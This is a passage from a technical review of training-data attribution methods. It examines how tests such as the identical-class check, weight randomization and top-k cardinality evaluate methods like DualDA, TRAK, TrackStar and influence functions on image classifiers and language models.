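Another of their experiments agrees better with the 2021 results. Models trained on MNLI tend to predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took test pairs on which BERT had made this mistake and measured the word overlap in the training pair that each method ranked first. Random training pairs had an overlap rate of 0.40. Last-layer distance and cosine scored 0.56, relative influence and gradient cosine scored 0.55, and the influence function, the gradient dot product and representer points scored 0.43. Normalization therefore helped find the training examples behind a known error, which is more useful than finding examples with the same label.

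They also computed similarities with sentence-BERT, a general-purpose text encoder, without fine-tuning it on the task. Its top-ranked pairs had overlap rates of only 0.38 to 0.39, so the 0.56 must come from what the classifier had learned, not from a general resemblance between texts.

### DualXDA and its perfect class score

Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025), in *DualXDA*, compared nine attribution methods on three image classifiers, using 2,000 test images per dataset: a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Their seven metrics include both class tests but not weight randomization. They changed the class tests to measure the average share of the top five training examples that match, which is less strict than requiring every example to match.

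Their own method, DualDA, replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine. This is a linear classifier that tries to score each training example's own class at least 1 higher than any other class, and pays a penalty for falling short. Its weights for class $c$ are an exact weighted sum of the training examples' hidden representations, so the score for class $c$ splits into one term per training example:

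$$\text{DualDA:}\quad \lambda_{i,c}\; h_i^\top h .$$

The coefficient $\lambda_{i,c}$ is zero for examples that the classifier separates by a wide margin, so only a few examples are relevant. A stronger penalty reduces their number further.

On AwA2, DualDA scores 100% on the identical class test, which its formula nearly guarantees. The coefficient is never negative for examples labelled $c$ and never positive for the others, so after a ReLU only examples with the predicted label can have a positive score, as with representer points.

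Yolcu and colleagues also prove that DualDA's scores equal each training example's influence on the support vector machine, except for examples exactly on the margin. This complicates the 2021 conclusion about influence functions, because it shows that an exact influence score can pass the class test perfectly when the classifier is convex and its Hessian is trivial to invert, as it is here.

The other methods scored below 0.2 on AwA2, except for representer points, TracIn and Arnoldi. LiSSA, Arnoldi and EK-FAC are different approximations of the influence function. The table shows the class-test results alongside those of two retraining experiments. Yolcu and colleagues ranked the training photographs by their average absolute score, then trained one new network on only the top tenth and another on only the bottom tenth. If the ranking is good, the first network should have high accuracy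 and the second low accuracy.

| Method | Class test | Accuracy from top 10% | Accuracy from bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualDA, strongest penalty | 1.00 | 87% | 12% |
| Representer points | 0.2 or more | 72% | 86% |
| TracIn | 0.2 or more | 66% | 55% |
| Arnoldi | 0.2 or more | 64% | 80% |
| Gradient cosine | below 0.2 | 82% | 74% |
| TRAK | below 0.2 | 67% | 86% |
| EK-FAC | below 0.2 | 60% | 78% |
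| Gradient dot product | below 0.2 | 57% | 84% |
| LiSSA | below 0.2 | 16% | 9% |

Gradient cosine's result is surprising because the method averaged 99.6% in 2021. Compression may be one cause. To save memory, Yolcu and colleagues reduced each gradient to 128 random projections, which adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{128}\approx 0.09$ to the cosine of two unrelated gradients. Among 37,000 unrelated examples, the largest error would be around 0.35, enough to rank an example of the wrong class above one whose true cosine is 0.3. Compression can't be the only cause, because TracIn used the same number of projections and did better. Still, the 2021 result for gradient cosine may not hold for the compressed version that large models require.

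LiSSA may have scored low simply because its ranking was reversed. The paper's influence formula keeps Koh and Liang's minus sign, which would put the most harmful examples at the top if the code follows the formula. The quanda paper, by an overlapping team, gives the formula without the minus sign.

Attribution methods rank quite differently on the identical-class test and in retraining. Gradient cosine fails the class test, but training on the tenth of examples it ranks highest produces a better network than using the top tenth from any other method except DualDA. The retraining order is different on CIFAR-10, where LiSSA's top tenth gives the highest accuracy, 69%, and gradient cosine's gives 27%, the lowest apart from some settings of DualDA.

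The retraining scores also need careful interpretation. On AwA2, networks trained on the top and bottom halves of LiSSA's ranking reach 51% and 48% accuracy, while every other competitor's halves give over 90%. With 80% of the photographs, LiSSA's figures are 79% and 81%. Accuracy would be expected to track the share of the data this closely if the ranking sorted the photographs by species, because each cut would then remove whole species. Yolcu and colleagues count LiSSA's 9% as the best result for the bottom tenth, but it may be weak evidence of which photographs matter.

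For the identical subclass test, they merged dissimilar classes in pairs, so a random choice within the right label succeeds half the time. No method exceeds 0.8 on AwA2. DualDA ranges from 0.45 to 0.70 there, depending on the penalty, so at its worst it does no better than a random choice. On MNIST it ranges from 0.72 to 0.96. Their average includes test images that the network misclassifies, which lowers the highest score a method can reach. Hanawa and colleagues excluded those images.

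DualDA's clearest advantage is speed. Including preparation time, it was 175 times as fast as the most efficient influence function on MNIST, 383 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 520 times as fast on AwA2. On AwA2, the slowest method, LiSSA, would have taken about a year to compute every training example's influence on itself. Checking a label takes almost no time, so nearly all the time these tests require is spent computing the scores.

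DualDA's average over all metrics ranked fourth on MNIST, second on CIFAR-10 and first on AwA2. That average gives equal weight to the linear datamodeling score, on which DualDA came third on AwA2, and a class test that its design almost guarantees it will pass. Yolcu and colleagues also highlight results with the penalty chosen separately for each metric, which a user can't do without knowing in advance which metric matters.

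### How quanda computes and classifies the checks

Bareeva and colleagues built quanda so that researchers could run such comparisons with shared code. In its version of the identical class test, called class detection, the user supplies the labels to check against. The example code uses the model's predicted labels, as in the original test. Quanda's weight randomization test also follows the original procedure, but its attribution methods take the label to be explained as an explicit input. A user can therefore give both networks the same label and avoid the ambiguity in the 2021 results.

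In their demonstration on Tiny ImageNet, they merged the cat and dog breeds, added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate pictures, and included 200 sketches of pandas labelled "basketball", all in one training set. A good method should rank the boxed pomegranates highly when the box causes a wrong prediction, and the sketches highly when the network labels another panda sketch "basketball". For a second network, they gave 30% of the training images wrong labels. Starting from a pretrained ResNet-18, the first network reached 56% accuracy and the second 43%.

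One later comparison covered representer points, an Arnoldi influence function, TracIn, TRAK and a random scorer. It used the subclass test but neither ordinary class detection nor weight randomization.

Bareeva and colleagues warn that two shortcuts weakened the methods. They ran TRAK with a single network, although its designers average over several, because quanda explains the decisions of one particular model. They also computed the influence function and TracIn from the last layer's gradients only, which leaves out most of the network. The effect of this restriction probably varies, since Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that including more of BERT's layers hardly changed the influence ranking. The restriction may also make class-test results depend more on the training label, because the last layer is the only one where the residual factors exactly out of the gradient dot product.

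The toolkit sorts its metrics into ground truth, downstream tasks and heuristics. Only the linear datamodeling score counts as ground truth. The downstream tasks include class detection, subclass detection and finding mislabelled data. Weight randomization falls under heuristics, which cover desirable properties and sanity checks.

Treating the class test as a task gives it a larger role than Hanawa and colleagues did. They presented it as a minimal requirement, so methods scoring 95% and 100% might both pass, whereas in a task every additional point counts. Bareeva and colleagues define the task as inferring the test point's label from the labels of the top-ranked examples. Engineers do need to find mislabelled data, but nobody needs an attribution method to recover a prediction they can read off the model.

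The current quanda documentation explains the reason for the test more carefully. It says the scores should predict the class "if the attributions are based on similarity". A method that estimates causal influence therefore need not meet this expectation, but the documentation's separate guide to reading the scores lists higher as better without repeating the condition.

Classifying the weight-randomization test as a heuristic seems about right. Scores from untrained networks can predict retraining results, so a nonzero correlation between scores before and after randomization is weak grounds for rejecting a method outright.

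### Top-k cardinality

Among the heuristics, quanda also includes a check that Hanawa and colleagues did not use. Top-k cardinality, which Bareeva and colleagues take from the paper on relative influence, measures how many different training examples appear in the top-ranked lists. If $T_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked examples for test point $z$, and there are $N$ test points, it is

$$\frac{\left|\,\bigcup_z T_k(z)\,\right|}{N\,k} .$$

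A method that returns the same list every time scores $1/N$, and one that never repeats an example scores 1. The maximum is lower if the training set has fewer than $Nk$ examples. The check needs no labels and no second network.

Barshan and colleagues' MNIST counts for 10,000 test images and $k=1$ correspond to 0.27 for the influence function and 0.88 for relative influence. A random scorer would get about 0.92 with 60,000 training images, so a high value is no evidence of quality, though the check is useful for low values.

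Three artificial scorers show what it adds. The example has ten balanced classes, 5,000 training examples and 2,000 test points, and the subclass test merges the classes into two groups of five. The first scorer draws a random number for every pair of test point and training example. The other two put examples with the predicted label first. Within each label, one draws a new random order for every test point, and the other draws one random order per network and uses it for all test points.

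| Scorer | Class test | Subclass test | Weight randomization, label fixed | Top-1 cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.82 |
| Predicted label first, new order each time | 100% | 20% | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Predicted label first, same order each time | 100% | 20% | 0.27 | 0.005 |

The last two scorers have the same expected results on all three 2021 tests. Only top-k cardinality shows that one of them returns the same cat photograph for every test point labelled "cat". Real measures can behave similarly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that badly fitted training examples dominated the influence function's lists across test sentences, and that normalization made the lists more varied.

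A correct method can also produce a low value. If a few training examples affect most predictions, as Wei and colleagues found for two film-review sentences out of 50, a correct method should keep returning them. DualDA repeats examples by design. At one strong penalty setting, about 0.1% of the AwA2 training photographs receive all the attribution for a prediction. That is at most 37 photographs per predicted class, or 1,850 for all 50 classes. With 2,000 test images and five places in each list, top-5 cardinality could not exceed 0.19. Yolcu and colleagues regard such sparsity as an advantage because short lists are easier for people to interpret.

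### Scores at the maximum

The identical-class test cannot help anyone choose a penalty for DualDA, because DualDA did best on it at every setting Yolcu and colleagues tried, across ten orders of magnitude. These settings performed very differently on other tests. On MNIST, a network trained on the top tenth of DualDA's ranking reached 41% accuracy with the weakest penalty and 98% with the strongest. But the weakest penalty scored perfectly at finding training images with a planted shortcut, while several stronger settings failed.

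The identical-class test still separates methods at the lower end. Five of the nine methods scored below 0.2 on AwA2, which is a good reason to check for a wrong sign, too few projections or a few dominant outliers before using their rankings as explanations. Such differences are harder to see with fewer classes. For example, one of quanda's ready-made class-detection benchmarks uses BERT on QNLI, a text task with two labels, where a random scorer gets about 50%.

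## Language models, where training examples have no class labels

The class tests need one label per training example, which the training text for language models doesn't have. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so a training sentence of 25 tokens contributes about 25 predictions, each with its own correct answer from a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. Treating the next token as the class doesn't help, because almost every training text would match a query whose answer is "the", and any text that mentions Warsaw, even a train timetable, would match a query whose answer is "Warsaw".

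The formulas change too. In a classifier's output layer, the dot product of two loss gradients is one product of residuals times one product of representations. For two texts it is a sum over all pairs of positions,

$$\sum_t\sum_s\,(r_t^\top r'_s)\,(h_t^\top h'_s) ,$$

where $r_t$ and $h_t$ are the residual and the hidden representation at position $t$ of one text, and $r'_s$ and $h'_s$ are those at position $s$ of the other. A pair of positions adds most when both have the same correct token, the model finds it hard to predict, and the contexts are similar.

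Researchers therefore choose a property that some training texts share with the query, such as a grammatical construction, a fact, a topic or an answer format, and count how often the top-ranked texts have it. A classifier's loss depends directly on the label, but a language model may never have used the chosen property. For a good test, researchers first have to show that the model learned its behavior on the query from texts with that property.

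### How often top-ranked sentences share the property

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed sentences with a given property from a training corpus, then trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. For the queries that only the full-corpus model got right, they checked how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences had the property. The corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

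Each grammatical query is a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and the model is right if it gives the correct one a higher probability. To isolate the construction, Sindlinger and colleagues rank a training sentence $z$ by the difference between its scores for the two,

$$R(s^+,z)-R(s^-,z) ,$$

where $s^+$ is the correct sentence and $s^-$ the incorrect one. They tested gradient cosine and two approximations of a normalized influence function. One is TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. The other, K-FAC, estimates the curvature of each layer separately. The baseline was BM25, a search-engine formula that counts shared words, gives rare ones more weight and uses no information from the model.

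The table shows the results for the largest corpus. The last three columns give the share of the top ten sentences that contain the construction.

| Construction | Example pair | Accuracy, full / filtered corpus | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75% / 50% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negation or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% / 54% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
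| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% / 91% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Questions with "which" and similar words | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% / 45% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC does best on every construction, but for all except the quantifiers, about half or more of its top-ranked sentences lack the construction. The second row is based on only 33 queries. Some of the errors come from the filters that automatically decide whether a sentence has the construction. In a hand-checked sample of candidates for the question construction, 38% of the sentences the filter selected didn't have it, and the filter missed 38% of those that did.

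Results are lower for facts than for grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues tested simple relations such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and counted a training sentence as a match if it mentioned both entities. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences matched in the corpus used for grammar, and 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia. Both figures are still far above chance, since a random ranking of the roughly five million candidate sentences would usually score well below 1%.

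BM25 scores 100% on reflexives. The two sentences in a pair differ only in a word such as "himself", so the difference in their BM25 scores picks out training sentences with that word, and the filter identifies reflexives by the same words. BM25's success here is much like that of the label-lookup rule, which passes the identical class test without using the model. BM25 scores about the same as K-FAC on questions and lower than the best attribution method on the other two constructions and on facts.

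Most of K-FAC's successes also come from matching words. Among its matches for reflexives, 96% contain the same reflexive as the query, and for words such as "anymore", 79% contain the same word. A high score therefore needn't mean that the method can find the construction when the words differ.

### Relevant sentences without the property

Many of the sentences that count as failures are still relevant. For example, Sindlinger and colleagues say that "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself", because both require a pronoun that agrees with "boy". For "anymore", a sentence with a negation but no word like "anymore" might help. For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, while 19% mentioned both. Others contained only the relation, such as "capital of" with a different country.

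This is a serious problem for any test that requires the top example to belong to the same category. However, negations and possessives are common in English, so finding them in a top-ten list is weak evidence that they helped. Retraining provides better evidence.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment on 15 grammatical phenomena, using five models with 67 million parameters and about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they ranked all the sentences by a normalized influence score, set aside those that contained the construction, and removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest. For every phenomenon and every model, retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with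 a median of about 12.

The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but on another phenomenon by only 0.3. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing those chosen by influence, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

Sentences with the construction made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences, and at most 34%. A same-construction test would therefore count most of the highest-ranked sentences as errors, even though many of them demonstrably matter as a group. The experiment doesn't show that each sentence matters individually. The largest losses tended to occur on phenomena the models had barely learned, so some of these losses may reflect fragile habits rather than grammar.

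The same ranking can also pass or fail depending on how narrowly the category is defined. One of Dai and colleagues' test pairs contrasts "themselves" with "itself" after a subject that contains a relative clause. Dai and colleagues classify the influential sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as lacking the construction because it has no relative clause. Sindlinger and colleagues' filter would count it as a match because it contains a reflexive.

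Chang and colleagues found a similar mismatch for facts in a much larger model, with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 365 million web passages. They measured how well each method retrieved passages that state a given fact, and how much one more training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top 10 | Rise in probability, in points |
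|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko, a general text encoder | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact, so a perfect score is 1. The two methods that ignore the model score best on this measure, but the passages TrackStar retrieves raise the probability of the answer more than twice as much as those BM25 retrieves. In a separate experiment with Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

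The further training step gives gradient methods an advantage, since they estimate the effect of this kind of step on the finished model. The experiment shows that a passage can strongly affect an answer without stating it, but it doesn't show which passages originally taught the model the fact. A passage that taught the fact early in training may have little effect when the finished model is trained on it again, because the model already predicts it well.

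### Answer format and subject matter

Topic could replace class in these tests, but texts on the same topic often share a format too. Many tests of factual knowledge, for example, are multiple-choice. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) separated topic from format by rewriting the questions in each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks covered trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer code. Two of the formats were yes-or-no, four were multiple-choice with different option labels, and one was JSON, a structured data format.

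This produced 35 datasets. Kim and colleagues computed loss gradients for 64 examples from each. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all pairs of examples, one from each dataset. Because gradients are noisier in some datasets than in others, they applied Spearman's correction for noisy measurements, using the average cosine similarity within each of the two datasets.

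Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the corrected cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same type of answer format. Between versions of the same benchmark with different types of format, it was about zero, no higher than between datasets that shared neither benchmark nor format type. By this measure, multiple-choice mathematics questions were more similar to multiple-choice trivia questions than to yes-or-no mathematics questions.

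So format matters far more than subject matter when the two conflict. But something specific to the benchmark still matters when the format is fixed. After the correction, a dataset's cosine with itself is exactly 1, while its cosine with a different benchmark in the same format is about 0.4. The difference could come from the subject or just from the way the questions are written.

The design also favors format over subject. Kim and colleagues took the gradient of the loss on the answer alone, and in most of the formats the answer is a single letter, number or word. The subject can then affect the gradient only through the model's internal activations. They left the input and output word tables out of the gradient so that shared answer tokens would not directly raise the similarity, but the error signal that reaches the other layers still depends on those tokens. The results come from fine-tuning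 examples of this kind and may not hold for ordinary text.

The preference for format also appears when selecting fine-tuning data. LESS, which selects examples by gradient cosine, chose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three target benchmarks. Examples answered with an option letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection for a multiple-choice benchmark as in the pool. Short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for a short-answer benchmark. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that matching the format often improves benchmark scores, so these selections may be useful. They dispute only the interpretation that LESS finds examples requiring the same reasoning skills as the benchmark.

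A same-topic test should include training texts on the query's topic in a different format, and texts in the query's format on a different topic. Otherwise a method can pass by matching format alone.

### Long texts, short texts and normalization

The large gradient norms that made dot products fail on classifiers are a bigger problem for language models, because a text's gradient sums contributions from all its tokens. Chang and colleagues found that without normalization, long irrelevant passages often ranked first. Dividing by the gradients' norms raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252 on web passages of up to 2,048 tokens.

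Current methods normalize in slightly different ways. LESS uses the cosine so that long answers don't dominate. Dai and colleagues divide the influence score by the length of the training example's rescaled gradient, as in relative influence. TrackStar divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size during training, compresses the result by random projection, reduces directions common to many gradients, and scales the vector to length 1. The common directions come partly from the queries. Queries built on one template, such as "... is located in the following country", share gradient directions that reflect the template, and if these aren't reduced, the top passages largely resemble the template.

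Normalization can overcorrect and favor very short texts. Suppose each token contributes a gradient of length 1, these gradients are orthogonal, and only one token is relevant to the query. A text of $T$ tokens then has a gradient of length $\sqrt T$, so its cosine with the query is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. The same relevant token counts three times as much in a text of 4 tokens as in one of 36. Sindlinger and colleagues observed this bias on Wikipedia, where 22% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten for facts were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

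Normalizing the whole text also doesn't help find the few tokens that matter. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model can only have learned such a fact from documents that state it, so the fact is close to a true class label. They also added distractors, which are documents phrased exactly like the query but about an irrelevant function. These play a role similar to the frogs under a cat's merged label in the identical subclass test.

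With one document per fact and no distractors, TRAK found about 90% of the correct documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and with distractors it found almost none. Gradient cosine stayed below 35% on this task. BM25 did well throughout because each function has a distinctive name.

Part of the trouble is that the usual loss gives little weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, then

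$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) .$$

The factor $1-p$ is close to zero for a fact the model has learned well, so the token that states the fact contributes little to the score. Yu and colleagues dropped this factor and scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with distractors, the unmodified gradient dot product found 1% of the correct documents, which is chance level. Dropping the factor alone raised this to 35%, using only the top tokens alone raised it to 30%, and making both changes raised it to 100%.

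In a related task with invented sorting rules, dropping the factor moved the highest scores to words that match the query's answer. This helps find the right document, but it could also raise the score of any document that contains the answer word, much as gradient cosine gives high scores to examples with the right class label. A retraining experiment on real facts is therefore more convincing. Removing the training documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% when TRAK used the original score and by 40% when it used the new loss.

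### Random weights

No published study appears to have tested training-data attribution on a text-generating language model by randomizing its weights. The BERT experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues used classifiers. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* used random weights only for image models, and its GPT-2 comparison began with pretrained weights. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) includes a random-weights control for a recommendation system built on a language model, but the scores are for words in the input, not training examples. Eleven of 20 words recurred when the weights were random, so such a control can be informative.

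Some studies track attribution during training but do not test a model with random weights. Kim and colleagues found that format already dominated attribution in a model trained on one billion tokens. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top-ranked passages stated the fact in question more often as training went on, so its rankings depend on what the model has learned.

In an untrained language model, the next token would play much the same role as the label in an untrained classifier. With 50,000 possible tokens, almost all of the double sum for the output layer would come from pairs of positions with the same next token, weighted by how similar their contexts are. The gradient dot product would therefore work roughly like a word-matching formula.

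This makes BM25 a rough substitute for the missing control. Where K-FAC clearly does better than BM25, as it does for quantifiers after "there", its scores probably reflect something from training beyond shared words. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that methods based on gradients, hidden representations and word overlap generally agree little. That is consistent with gradient methods measuring more than shared words, although noise in the scores would also lower the agreement.

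Sindlinger and colleagues' filtered models could be a more specific control than random weights. If a model trained almost entirely without reflexives still ranks sentences with "himself" first for a query about "himself", the same ranking from the full model can't show that it learned the construction from those sentences.
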